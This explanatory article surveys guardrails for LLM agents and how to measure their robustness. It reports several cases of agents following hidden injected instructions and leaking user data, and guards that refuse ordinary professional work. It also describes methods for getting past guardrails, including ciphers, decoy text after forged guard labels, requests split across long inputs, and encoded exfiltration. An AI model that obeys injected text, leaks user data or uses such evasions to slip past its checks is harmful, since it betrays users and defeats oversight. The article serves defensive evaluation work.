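# Measuring how well guardrails for LLM applications withstand adversarial inputs, and comparing guarded with unguarded agents

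## Guardrails, agents and adversarial inputs

A guardrail is a filter that developers place around a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. It checks what goes into the model, what comes out, or what the model tries to do with other software, and it can block or change any of these. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) defines a guardrail as an algorithm that takes in data such as a model's inputs and outputs and determines whether and how to act on them to reduce risk. The filter is separate from the model, so developers can swap it or switch it off without retraining the model.

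Adversarial inputs are texts, images or files made to get past guardrails. Guardrail makers publish detection rates, which are often high, but these rates don't measure how much safer a guardrail makes the product around it. Measuring that requires running the same attacks on the same system with and without the guardrail.

The comparison matters most for agents, because a successful attack on a chatbot produces bad text, while one on an agent can send the user's private mail to a stranger. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes an agent as a system that accomplishes tasks on a user's behalf, with a model, a set of tools (outside functions that the model can call) and instructions from the developer. Some tools only fetch data, for instance by searching the web, while others take actions such as sending an email or changing a customer's record. The agent runs in a loop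 in which the model calls a tool and the result is added to its context (the text it works from), until the model gives an answer with no further tool call.

### One request through an email agent

*AgentDojo* (2024), a test environment by Debenedetti and colleagues, includes a simulated office with 24 tools for things like email and a calendar. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives an example of what its agents do: summarise the unread emails and forward the summary to the team lead. The agent handles the request roughly as follows, and a guardrail can be placed at every step.

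1. The user's message arrives. An input check can read it before the model does.
2. The model reads the message along with the developer's instructions and proposes a tool call, to open the inbox. A tool check can inspect the call and its arguments before the software executes it.
3. The tool returns the emails. Another check can scan them before they enter the model's context. This is the first point at which text by strangers reaches the agent.
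4. The model writes the summary and proposes a second tool call, to send an email with a given recipient and body. A check here has the action itself in view, and the software can also pause until a person approves.
5. The model tells the user that the job is done. An output check can read this last message before the user does.

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, part of the documentation for the company's agent-building kit, covers all these positions. Input guardrails in that kit run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that writes the final answer. In a product where one agent hands work to others, neither check covers the tool calls in the middle. OpenAI advises putting validation next to the tool that has the side effect, which seems right because an output check at step 5 cannot stop a bad email sent at step 4. Developers can make the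 model wait for the input check or run both at once to save time, but if they run both at once, the agent may have started work before the check flags a problem.

*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025), which describes Meta's guardrail kit for agents, gives the example of an attack on an agent that plans holidays and browses travel sites. An attacker has hidden an instruction on a review page telling the agent to summarise the user's chat history and send it to the attacker's server. A small classifier called PromptGuard scans the page, and if it detects the instruction, the software drops the page. If PromptGuard misses it, a second guardrail called AlignmentCheck, in which a larger model audits the agent's reasoning, should flag the shift away from travel planning and halt the run before any data leaves. The example shows how the designers intend the layers to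 work together, but it is not evidence that the design works.

### What guardrails are made of

The simplest guardrails are pattern rules, such as lists of banned terms, limits on input length, and regular expressions (search patterns for text). They stop phrases that someone has anticipated. Perplexity filters instead flag text that a language model rates as very improbable, on the assumption that machine-made attack strings look like gibberish. They do badly on attacks written in ordinary prose. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia et al., 2025) compared 15 defences on 11,387 prompts, 1,844 of them malicious, and the perplexity filter caught 9% of the malicious ones.

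Small classifiers learn from labelled examples instead. In the same comparison, a random forest, an older statistical method that here used only the words in the prompt, caught 62% of the malicious prompts. A fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, a small language-processing network, caught 96%. Both were trained on other portions of the same datasets, which inflates their scores. PromptGuard 2, the current version of the classifier in the travel example, is another small classifier. Its smaller model has 22 million parameters and takes about 19 milliseconds per classification on a data-centre chip, so it is small and fast enough for a developer to run on every web page and email.

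Larger language models can serve as guards too. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 model to read a list of forbidden categories and a conversation, then answer "safe" or "unsafe" and name the category. Because the list is part of the guard's input, a developer can change it without retraining. The guard judges the user's prompt and the assistant's response as separate tasks. In one example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. A guard that judged only the harmless question would miss the criminal planning in the answer.

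Later guards vary this design. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) adds a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context. It also describes a version that classifies an answer piece by piece during generation, so the software can cut off a harmful answer midway. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a guard that chooses a label by reasoning from a written policy, which the developer supplies at the time of use. According to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), this guard is slow and expensive to run at scale, and classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better. OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to select which content its own internal guard of this type examines.

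Finally, some guardrails are ordinary code with no language model in them. CodeShield, another part of LlamaFirewall, searches code that an agent has written for known insecure patterns, such as a database query with raw user input pasted into it. For the email agent, such a check could look up the recipient's address in the company directory and reject any address that isn't listed. No wording in an injected email can change the result of that lookup, but the email could still lead the agent to send the wrong file to a permitted address.

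### Scores, thresholds and the two errors

Most trained guards score an item before classifying it. Llama Guard's score comes from the probability of the first word of its answer, "safe" or "unsafe". The developer picks a threshold, and the guardrail blocks whatever scores above it. The guardrail can block a harmless item (a false positive) or let a harmful one through (a miss). Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false positives, and raising it does the reverse, so reducing both at once requires a better guard.

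According to the model card for Meta's *Llama-Guard-4-12B*, the guard caught 69% of unsafe English model outputs (its recall), missed the other 31%, and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones. The 11% is worse than it may look, because harmless traffic usually far outweighs harmful traffic. If 100 of 10,000 answers were unsafe, a guardrail with these rates would stop 69 of them, along with about 1,090 of the 9,900 safe answers.

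A guardrail can look excellent when only one of its error rates is considered. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guards on 1,445 prompts. The Llama Guard models passed 97–99% of the harmless prompts but caught only 4.5–21.8% of the harmful ones. Zizzo and colleagues found the opposite problem with an input check modelled on NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit. It caught 85% of malicious prompts, but 69% of everything it flagged was harmless.

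One remedy is to fix the rate of one type of error and report the other. Chennabasappa and colleagues set each PromptGuard model's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless English prompts, then measured the share of attacks it caught. The larger PromptGuard 2 model caught 97.5% and its predecessor 21.2%. Yet the predecessor scored slightly higher on AUC, a common summary of performance across all possible thresholds (0.987 against 0.98). A developer choosing by AUC would therefore have picked the model that caught far fewer attacks when both flagged 1% of harmless prompts.

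Qwen3Guard shows what moving the line does to a published score. In strict mode "controversial" counts as unsafe, and in loose mode it counts as safe. The Qwen Team report F1, a 0–100 measure that combines recall with the share of flagged items that are truly harmful:

| Prompt set | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |

These results are for one model, the 8-billion-parameter version. The people who labelled the two datasets used different standards, and each mode suits one of the datasets. The Qwen Team's headline average uses the better mode for each dataset, but a developer has to pick a mode without knowing which one will suit their product's traffic.

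### Who the attacker is

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes an input meant to get content or actions that the developer forbids. The likely victim is the company or someone else. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that the agent will read, and the victim is typically the user. AgentDojo places its injected tasks in email bodies, files and similar material. For example, a user might ask for a summary of an inbox in which one email contains an instruction to send the user's calendar to an outside server.

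Researchers use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" loosely. Zizzo and colleagues count jailbreaks as one route to prompt injection, and Chennabasappa and colleagues describe jailbreaks embedded in third-party content. It is safer to classify an attack by who wrote the text and whom it is meant to harm.

A filter has to detect different things in jailbreaks and injections. In a jailbreak, the user's message contains the harmful request, perhaps in disguise, so an input check at step 1 at least examines the right text. In an injection, the user's message is harmless, so that check has nothing to find. The injected text may not look harmful either. "Forward this file to that address" is ordinary office work when the user asks for it. AgentDojo also runs its injected tasks as if the user had requested them, to learn whether the agent can do them at all. The injected request is a problem because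 it doesn't come from the user, and a guard that Meta trained on categories such as violence and criminal planning has no label for that.

So a tester needs separate test material for each kind of attacker. *StepGuard* (2026), which places a guard model just before tool execution, uses AgentDojo for injections and measures attack success and the agent's performance on its real tasks. For malicious users, it uses AgentHarm, a set of openly harmful tasks that take an agent several steps.

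### The refusals trained into the model

An "unguarded agent" is the same agent without the guardrail under test. It still has some protection, because developers train their models to decline harmful requests. To a user, a refusal by the model can look much the same as a block by the guardrail.

A model's trained refusals can be strong. When the Qwen Team needed unsafe answers as training data, safety-trained models rarely produced any, so the team had to use base models without that training. OpenAI reports that its open model gpt-oss-120b, without a separate filter, avoided unsafe output on 98–99% of prompts built with known jailbreaks. On longer conversations that OpenAI chose to be harder, the figure fell to 69% in the weakest category, nonviolent wrongdoing. A filter in front of the model could therefore prevent much more unsafe output on the second test than on the first, where the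 model produced almost none.

Zizzo and colleagues compared guardrails with Vicuna-13B, an open chat model running without one. It refused 64% of the malicious prompts, more than the random forest caught and far more than the 17% that OpenAI's moderation service flagged. They conclude that the choice of guardrail depends on the model's own defences, because the two overlap. Young similarly objects that benchmarks often consist of obviously harmful requests that a safety-trained model would refuse even without a filter.

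*0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) measures how far the requests a guard blocks overlap with those the model would refuse anyway. WildGuard, a language-model guard from the research institute Allen AI, blocked 100 out of 100 plainly worded harmful requests. But the Qwen model it protected complied with only 3% of them without a guard, so even a perfect filter could lower that rate by three percentage points at most. The benefit was larger for Pixtral-12B, which complied with 60% of such requests when they were presented as images of text. A guard able to read images cut that to 2%.

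Zhang and colleagues also disguised the requests as code to complete or as formal logic, and sent them to two other pairings of WildGuard with an open model. WildGuard now blocked 28 to 30 of every 100 requests. The share of attacks that succeeded fell by only 9 to 20 percentage points, so between a third and two-thirds of the blocked attacks would have failed anyway. A filter's detection rate counts all of those blocks as successes, so judging whether a guardrail makes an agent safer also requires knowing how many of the blocked attacks would otherwise have worked.

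## How adversarial inputs get past guardrails

An attack on a guarded agent succeeds only if it gets past the filter and still works on the model behind it. These aims often conflict, because text scrambled enough to fool the filter may also confuse the model, and a model that understands the text may refuse. Most of the studies below tested guards on their own, so they report bypass rates, the share of attacks that the guard lets through. Some of those attacks would have failed against the model.

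### The filter and the model read the text differently

A guard is trained mostly on ordinary English, while the large model behind it can often decode misspellings, code words and ciphers. An attacker can therefore write a harmful request in a form that only the model can decode.

Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, took 100 plainly unsafe prompts and 100 safe ones and altered both sets in the same ways. They gave the results to 15 models: 13 purpose-built guards and two set-ups of Mistral 7B, a general model prompted to act as a guard. These are the results for Llama Guard 3 8B, by far the most downloaded guard at the time, and for one of IBM's Granite Guardian models:

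| Alteration | Llama Guard 3 8B: unsafe missed | Llama Guard 3 8B: safe flagged | Granite Guardian 3 2B: unsafe missed | Granite Guardian 3 2B: safe flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| One wrong letter per keyword | 13% | 2% | 0% | 62% |
| Lookalike characters in keywords | 10% | 21% | 0% | 99% |
| Letter-shift cipher | 74% | 3% | 43% | 29% |
| Morse code | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

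Typos didn't seem to help harmful prompts get past Granite Guardian, but apparently because it had learned to treat damaged text as unsafe, whatever the text meant. Llama Guard passed everything written in Morse code and Granite Guardian flagged all of it, so neither was classifying the messages by their meaning.

Guardrails miss more unsafe prompts when the attacker can pick the best alteration for each one. Llama Guard 3 8B then missed 20% of unsafe prompts with typos, 32% with disguised keywords and all of them with ciphers. It also missed 32% when Bassani and Sanchez rewrote the prompts by hand as euphemisms. CodeChameleon, a published attack that encrypts the request inside a programming task and supplies the decryption routine, got 87 of the 100 prompts past it. Another attack searches for meaningless tokens (word fragments) to add to a prompt. Adding one such token fooled the 15 models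 44.5% of the time on average.

Some guards' training data probably included the published attacks. When Bassani and Sanchez reworded a known role-play template but kept its logic, the share of unsafe prompts that Granite Guardian 3 2B missed rose from 0% to 98%. The study is good evidence of weaknesses like this one, but doing well on it is poor evidence that a guard is strong. It used only 100 blatant prompts, all in English, and a guard that did well on those might do worse on subtler ones.

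Training could teach a guard to read some of these ciphers, but decoding takes computation. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2025) starts from a theorem by Ball and colleagues about time-lock puzzles, which take a fixed amount of step-by-step computation to solve. If such puzzles exist, an attacker can hide instructions in a prompt so that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish it from an innocent one. The proof uses an artificial model built to solve the puzzles. The paper argues that ordinary models do something similar when they decode a message letter by letter, which takes more steps than a quick filter can run. The theorem doesn't cover such simple ciphers, and a guard could learn any particular one, but an attacker can always switch to another.

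One study tested 14 guards on 4,000 prompts per type of attack. Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard 8B gave ordinary jailbreaks an average harm score of 0.99 out of 1, but gave jailbreaks that are slow to decode only 0.14. DeepSeek-R1, a very large reasoning model used as a guard, scored the slow ones at 0.95 but took about 70 times as long as fast classifiers. Few developers would run so slow a guard on every message. Blocking all encoded text is also unattractive, because programmers and students send it for ordinary reasons.

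According to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026), Rony Utevsky, a researcher at Adversa, placed encrypted instructions and their key on a web page. When asked to summarise the page, the commercial chatbot Grok decrypted the instructions and sent the user's personal data to the attacker's address. A guardrail that scans the page as static text has nothing to flag, because the instructions become readable only after the model decrypts them.

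### The harm is not visible in the piece checked

An injection can look harmless even in plain text. *SoK* (2026), a classification of prompt injections, has a separate class for instructions disguised as a routine step in the task. *AttriGuard* (2026) notes that pattern-based filters become unreliable when an injection reads like company policy.

*Blind Spots in the Guard* (Pai, 2026) compared two kinds of injection on 45 tasks involving financial, legal and general documents. The first kind used standard templates that openly order the model to change course. For the second, a language model wrote each injection with the same malicious goal but in the vocabulary and tone of the surrounding document. The detectors were general-purpose models shown a few examples of injected and clean text. With Llama 3.1 8B as the detector, detection fell from 93.8% for the templates to 9.7% for the injections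 written to match the document. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it fell from 100% to 55.6%.

Llama also labelled 118 of its 122 misses clean with high confidence, so sending uncertain cases to a human reviewer would have caught almost none of them. Adding three examples of disguised injections to the detector's instructions raised Gemini's detection rate for disguised injections to 90.4%, but Llama's only to 19.4%.

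These figures don't translate directly into harm. As the agent, Llama followed 18.9% of the template injections and only 11.8% of the disguised ones, so the disguise made injections harder for Llama to detect but also less effective. With Gemini, the disguise made injections both harder to detect and more effective, and the agent followed 65.9% of the disguised injections compared with 55.4% of the templates. *The Framing Gap* (2026) found a larger effect of this kind on agents. The model it tested ignored ten types of overt injection but leaked the same data in 52% of cases on average when the request read like part of the task.

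Pai also tried Llama Guard 3, which caught 11.1% of the templates and none of the disguised injections. These results count less against the guard than they seem to, because injections fall outside its harm categories, as Pai (2026) explains in *PARSE*. The test also used stand-in injections because the original texts had not survived in the logs. *PARSE* tested the newer Llama Guard 4 on 122 tasks built around real filings, regulations and research abstracts. With the guard, attack success fell from 25.4% to 18.9%, but the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 91.8% to 64.8%. Pai attributes the loss to the guard refusing ordinary professional content.

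Attackers can also split a harmful request into pieces. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers targeting an earlier version of Anthropic's filters scattered fragments of a question through a long, harmless-looking prompt and had the model reassemble them. Guards that read input one short section at a time are especially vulnerable. In *Prompt Overflow*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested malicious prompts that the larger PromptGuard 2 model caught when they were short. Over 99% got past it when spread thinly through a very long input. Spreading a request over several turns of a conversation should also work against a guard that reads each message alone, because no single message contains the whole request.

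### The guard judges the wrong text

A guard that is itself a language model receives its instructions and the content it must judge as one stream of text. In many formats, plain-text labels mark where the content begins, but the content can include the same labels. Kanwat (2026), in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, studied attacks that follow a harmful request with forged labels and a harmless decoy sentence. The guard then has two complete grading tasks in its input, and it appears to answer the last one. The application passes on the harmful request unchanged, with the guard's approval. Kanwat calls this target rebinding.

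The main experiment used Shieldstral, a guard from Mistral AI with 3 billion parameters. The developer gives it a safety question (the query) and a text to judge (the document), and it returns a probability that the text is unsafe. Kanwat fixed the procedure in advance and took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection. Shieldstral flagged 75 of them with a score above 0.9, and those 75 are the denominator here:

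| Text added after the harmful request | Share of requests cleared |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| A plain instruction to disregard the text above | 0% |
| Neutral filler of similar length | 0% |
| A forged document | 9% |
| A forged query and document | 100% (75 of 75) |
| A forged instruction, query and document | 92% |

The plain instruction got no requests past the guard, and adding it to the forged pair made the attack slightly less effective. This suggests that the guard was not obeying the attacker. Telling the guard to ignore instructions inside the content did not help because the attack contains none. Escaping or stripping the labels also did little, leaving the bypass rate at 88–93%.

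In a follow-up with 39 requests, Kanwat kept the attack fixed and varied only the decoy. A harmless decoy got every request past the guard, a slightly suspicious one got 33% past, and one that the guard flags when it appears alone got none past. A larger planned test with 40 decoys showed the same trend. The slightly suspicious decoy scored 0.03 alone, but the median score of the attacked text was 0.71, so the original request still had some influence. An attempt to locate the mechanism inside the network was uninformative, so the explanation rests on the guard's behaviour.

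Kanwat then built a benchmark, GuardRebind, that runs 52 families of forged structure against five guards. Each guard received 600 harmful items, except gpt-oss-safeguard, which received 200. The percentages count only items that the guard flags without an attack:

| Guard | Items flagged without an attack | Cleared by the strongest family | Cleared by a forgery of the guard's own format | Cleared by the strongest forgery with a harmful decoy |
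|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral 3B | 300 | 99.2% | 71.7% | 13.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 374 | 100% | 100% | 11.1% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 168 | 100% | 73.6% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 536 | 93.4% | 81.7% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 113 | 100% | 71.7% | 9.4% |

The "strongest family" figures favour the attacker, because Kanwat picked the family for each guard after seeing the results. The forgeries of each guard's own format are a fairer measure, since Kanwat chose them before the test run, and they still succeeded 72–100% of the time. The result for gpt-oss-safeguard is the most worrying for designers, because that guard already uses the obvious fix of keeping the developer's policy in a separate system message that the content cannot enter.

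The guards don't all fail for the same reason. ShieldGemma cleared about as many items with a harmful decoy as with a harmless one, so it can't have been grading only the decoy. Llama Guard 3 cleared 41.2% of its items when harmless text followed the request with no forged labels. Rebinding explains the results best for Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard.

As a defence, Kanwat retrained Shieldstral to score a text at least as high as its most harmful part. The original guard scored the whole text, the request and the decoy separately, and the highest score became the training target. On attack structures, decoys and forged queries that were absent from training, the bypass rate fell from 75.0% to 0.8% and 1.6% in two training runs. The retrained guard caught about the same share of ordinary harmful texts as before, roughly 47%, though the test was too imprecise to rule out a meaningful loss.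 A simpler defence, a program that flags anything resembling a forged label, let through 23.2% of the same attacks, nearly all with labels in languages missing from its list. It also wrongly flagged more than half of a set of harmless forms, FAQs and similar structured texts.

All the attacks behind the 0.8–1.6% figure put the forged text after the request. Kanwat next gave a search program the retrained guard's score and let it try up to 300 variations per item. The program got past the guard on 47 of 50 items, in most cases by moving the forged text in front of the request, where the training examples had rarely put it. A fixed list of 684 attacks got past the guard on only four of the same 50 items, so an evaluator using just the list would have reported a bypass rate of 8% instead of 94%.

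On 26 of the 47 items, the search also succeeded with harmless text alone, so about half of the remaining weakness doesn't depend on forged labels. Kanwat measured only whether requests got past the guard, and did not test whether a model would carry them out or whether the attack works through retrieved documents and tool results.

### Harmless context changes the verdict

Harmless text can change a guard's verdict even without an attacker. Many products use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds documents related to the user's question and adds them to the model's input. A guard that checks this combined input has to classify a question surrounded by several pages of other text.

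*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested how often the extra material changes a guard's verdict. The study attached the five best-matching Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful questions from seven benchmarks. Five guards judged every question with and without the passages: Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, and two open OpenAI models prompted to act as guards. Since the passages don't make a harmful question safe, a reliable guard should give the same verdict both times.

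On average, the verdict flipped for 10.9% of questions, and 72% of the flips turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. Llama Guard 4 did worst, with flips on 24% of questions. About nine in ten of those flips were for the worse, so the passages made it miss roughly a fifth of all the harmful questions in the test. For the output check, the guards judged 54,179 answers from eight models, seeing the question with and without the passages, and 8.4% of verdicts flipped. Of the 150 flips that She and colleagues labelled by hand, 64% were for the worse.

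One passage caused most of the flips, and using up to ten added few more, which suggests that length isn't the main cause. Randomly chosen passages also caused flips, more than relevant ones for some guards and fewer for others. On 1,569 safe questions that sound risky, the passages flipped about 14% of the input verdicts, and two-thirds of those flips corrected a wrong "unsafe" verdict. Encyclopaedia text seems to push guards towards "safe" whatever the question, which reduces false positives on harmless questions but increases misses on harmful ones.

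She and her colleagues tried two remedies. Giving the larger OpenAI model more time to reason reduced the flip rate by about 0.5 percentage points on inputs and 1.5 on outputs. Telling the guards to ignore retrieved documents reduced flips in most cases, but for four of the five input guards it raised the share of flips that were for the worse.

Kanwat's results suggest how an attacker could exploit the same weakness. With up to 300 tries per item, a search that added only harmless text got 35 of 50 harmful items past the original Shieldstral. A developer can avoid the problem by showing the guard only the user's question, but then the guard can't catch an injection hidden in the documents.

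### The content never reaches the check

Some deployments cut long inputs down to the guard's length limit, as Zhou and colleagues note, so the guard can't flag anything in the part that was removed.

The guard's input format can also leave out some of what the agent reads. Kanwat points out that the templates of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard have the guard judge only the last user turn. A format built around a user's message and an assistant's reply has no natural place for a web page or an email that a tool has fetched, so the developer has to present that content as if the user had written it, or leave it out.

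Attacks can get past a guardrail through content it doesn't check. The guard in *LEANGUARD* (2026) checks an agent's tool calls against formal rules, and it cut the success rate of direct prompt injections on the DTap benchmark from 57.9% to 5.9%. But it doesn't check the agent's replies, and some attacks aim only to make the agent tell the user something harmful. In the customer-service and travel tasks, these attacks succeeded in 41.0% of unguarded runs and 30.2% of guarded ones. Tests limited to attacks that need a tool call would not have revealed this weakness.

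Mismatched formats can also produce misleading test results. *ToolSafe* (2026) presents a guard for tool calls whose software expects the agent to write each call as plain text with fixed markers. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) tried to run it with GPT-5.1, which tends to use its own built-in call format. The software failed to recognise most of the calls, so the tools never ran and the agent stopped after a few rounds. No attack got past the guard, but an agent that does nothing does no harm. The researchers left the result blank, whereas a careless tester could have credited the guard with the low attack success.

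### The harm is in an action or a disguised answer

Output filters usually check for harmful text, but an agent can do harm through a tool call while its text stays harmless. *Mind the GAP* (2026) examined 17,420 interactions with six models and found that safe text did not guarantee safe tool calls. When the developer's instructions were neutral about safety, 76–89% of interactions with at least one tool call included an attempt at a forbidden one, depending on the model. The study did not test guardrails, but a filter that reads only the agent's messages would miss those calls.

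An attacker can have the model disguise harmful text in its answer. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who told a model to replace sensitive terms with innocent code words. A filter that checks only the answer misses the harmful content, which anyone who has also read the prompt can decode. Anthropic's researchers therefore replaced separate input and output filters with one that checks the answer together with the prompt.

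People paid to attack both designs found 13 serious breaches of the old one in 695,000 queries and two of the new one in 226,000, or roughly half as many per query. The new design is plausibly harder to breach, but two breaches are too few to be sure. At the old rate, about four would be expected in 226,000 queries, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about a fifth of the time. The two designs also protected different models. The new design cost about 50% more to run.

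An attacker who uses disguise to get past a filter may get a worse answer than the model would otherwise give. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of hard science questions, which it answered with 74.2% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer.

An attacker stealing data only needs to disguise it until it leaves the system. *The Framing Gap* tested a check on everything an agent sends out. The check stopped every plain-text leak, but 33% of attacks got through when the agent encoded the secret in a way the check was not set up for. Limiting the agent to a list of permitted destinations worked better, as did splitting the agent so that the part that reads untrusted text cannot act on it. Neither defence has to recognise the secret, so disguising it does not help the attacker.

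## Defining the bypass rate and the robustness gap

The bypass rate is the share of attacks that a filter lets through. The robustness gap is how many fewer attacks succeed against the agent once the filter is in place. A low bypass rate doesn't guarantee a large gap, because some of the attacks the filter blocks would have failed without it, as Zhang and colleagues found with WildGuard.

### Begin with the claim

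The claim "this guardrail makes our agent robust" is untestable because it doesn't specify an attacker or a standard of success. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has a five-step process for evaluating safeguards against misuse, which starts with developers stating the requirements their safeguards should satisfy.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out what such a statement has to contain. They compare attack tests with drug trials. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the old one. Doctors care about those percentages because they are estimates of survival among patients in general. Statisticians call the underlying quantity the estimand. An attack success rate (ASR) is an estimate too, and its estimand is the probability that an attack succeeds. Three things fix that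 probability:

- **The success criterion** is the exact rule for which behaviour counts as a successful attack. For the email agent, it might be that a message containing the user's calendar reaches an outside address.
- **The distribution of goals** covers what attackers want and how often they want each thing. A test made up mostly of data theft estimates a different quantity from one made up mostly of deleted files.
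- **The conditions** cover what the attacker knows, can reach and can spend, including the number of tries.

Two ASRs can be compared if their estimands are comparable, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, and if each ASR measures its estimand accurately, which they call measurement validity.

Published comparisons fail both. One study reported an ASR of 89% for its new attack method and 31% for an older one, but the new method had 392 responses per goal to choose from and the older one had only one. This is like comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another, and more data would not fix it.

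An attack success rate (ASR) is not a valid measure if the prompts don't break the policies they are supposed to break. One set of 160 prompts, meant to violate AI companies' usage policies, included ten about political activities. Complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten, while seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. An agent that answers all ten gets a very high ASR on them without having done much wrong, and a guardrail that blocks them all gets credit for a large improvement. Errors by the judge can also distort a comparison, especially if the judge errs more often on one version of the agent than on the other.

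Testing one agent with and without a guardrail is easier than comparing two products, because the tester can hold the criterion, the goals and the conditions fixed and change one thing. The claim still has to spell them out. An invented claim about the email agent could read:

The attacker can place text in one incoming email, cannot see the guardrail's verdicts, and has one attempt per goal. On AgentDojo's office tasks, the agent carries out the attacker's instruction in 40% of attacks without the guardrail and 10% with it. At the threshold used in this test, the guardrail blocks 1% of harmless emails.

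The measured rates may change if any part of the test setup changes. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) attacked a guard model placed around Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model. A search program that assembled prompts from stock sentences succeeded on 74% of attempts without the guard and 3% with it. A language model that rewrote its own attack prompts succeeded on 19% of attempts with the guard, using a thirtieth of the search budget. Quoting the 3% without naming the attacker would mislead a customer who faces the second kind.

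A claim about a guardrail's robustness should include its false positive rate, because a guardrail can achieve a low attack success rate by blocking nearly everything. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested guardrails for household robots in a simulator. The RoboSafe guardrail cut the share of attacks that ended in harm from 47.7% to 5.8%, the best result in the study. It also stopped 91% of safe instructions, so the robot completed 11% of its ordinary tasks, down from 65% without a guardrail.

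### Why the claim has to be about rates

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) uses mathematical logic to argue that no finite set of guardrails can guarantee that nothing gets past it. Vassilev, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that no finite set of mathematical rules can derive every true mathematical statement. One version of Vassilev's result covers prompts of unlimited length, and another covers real models, which accept only a limited amount of text.

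The proof treats a guardrail as a checker that accepts a statement only when it has a proof of it. It then follows a 1974 version of Gödel's argument by Gregory Chaitin:

1. Take the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than *n*". There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, since anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless text, but only finitely many programs of length *n* or less. So the statement is true of some forbidden prompts.
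2. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of them. A program could then go through every prompt and every possible proof until it found a verified case, and output that prompt.
3. That program is short. The only part of it that grows with *n* is the number *n* itself, which takes few digits to write down. For large *n*, a program shorter than *n* has therefore output a prompt that no program that short can output, which is a contradiction.
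4. So there are true statements about forbidden prompts that the checker can never verify.

Vassilev's last step, concluding that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, is weaker than the rest of the argument. The truth that the checker can't verify is about the length of the shortest program that outputs the prompt, which has no obvious bearing on whether the prompt is harmful. The proof also draws its prompts from the set that the policy already blocks. The conclusion can't hold for every guardrail, because a filter that blocks every message is a finite rule that nobody can bypass. It needs a further condition, such as that the guardrail lets useful messages through.

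*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) includes that condition. It shows that no algorithm for deciding which programs an agent may run can block every dangerous program and no others, because no algorithm can determine for every program whether it does something dangerous. A finite blacklist can't even block all the dangerous programs, because there are infinitely many of them. These results don't rule out a filter that blocks every program, but such a filter would be useless.

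Neither paper shows how common the gaps in a real guardrail are, or how hard they are to find. Vassilev points out that the proof doesn't show attackers how to construct an attack, and that adding rules for newly discovered attacks makes further attacks harder. In NIST's announcement of the proof, Vassilev describes the goal as reaching a point where finding a new exploit takes more resources than attackers have.

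It is more useful to ask how often attackers get through and how much effort it takes them. Kanwat's retrained guard shows why both matter, since it held up well against a fixed list of attacks but not against a program that searched for them. Theory had already guaranteed, or nearly guaranteed, some failures, but it took the test to show that a few hundred tries were enough.

### Bypass rate, ASR, gap and relative reduction

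The basic quantities are simple:

- bypass rate = attacks the guardrail lets through ÷ all attacks
- ASR = attacks that achieve the attacker's goal ÷ all attacks
- robustness gap = unguarded ASR − guarded ASR
- relative reduction = robustness gap ÷ unguarded ASR

Chouldechova and colleagues note that most published ASRs count goals rather than attacks, so a goal achieved on the fiftieth attempt counts as one success. With one attempt per goal, the two counts are the same.

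The gap and the relative reduction can give opposite impressions. For a model that complies with only 3% of harmful requests, like the Qwen model mentioned earlier, a perfect filter would produce a relative reduction of 100% but a gap of three percentage points. A report that gives both the guarded and unguarded ASRs lets the reader calculate either figure.

The bypass rate depends on which attacks are in the denominator. Some researchers divide by all attacks, and others count only the items that the guardrail flags when no attack is applied. In Kanwat's benchmark, Llama Guard 3 1B flagged 374 of 600 harmful items before any attack and missed the other 226. Adding harmless text got 41.2% of the 374 flagged items, or about 154, past the guardrail. If the 226 original misses still got through, the bypass rate over all 600 items would be 63%.

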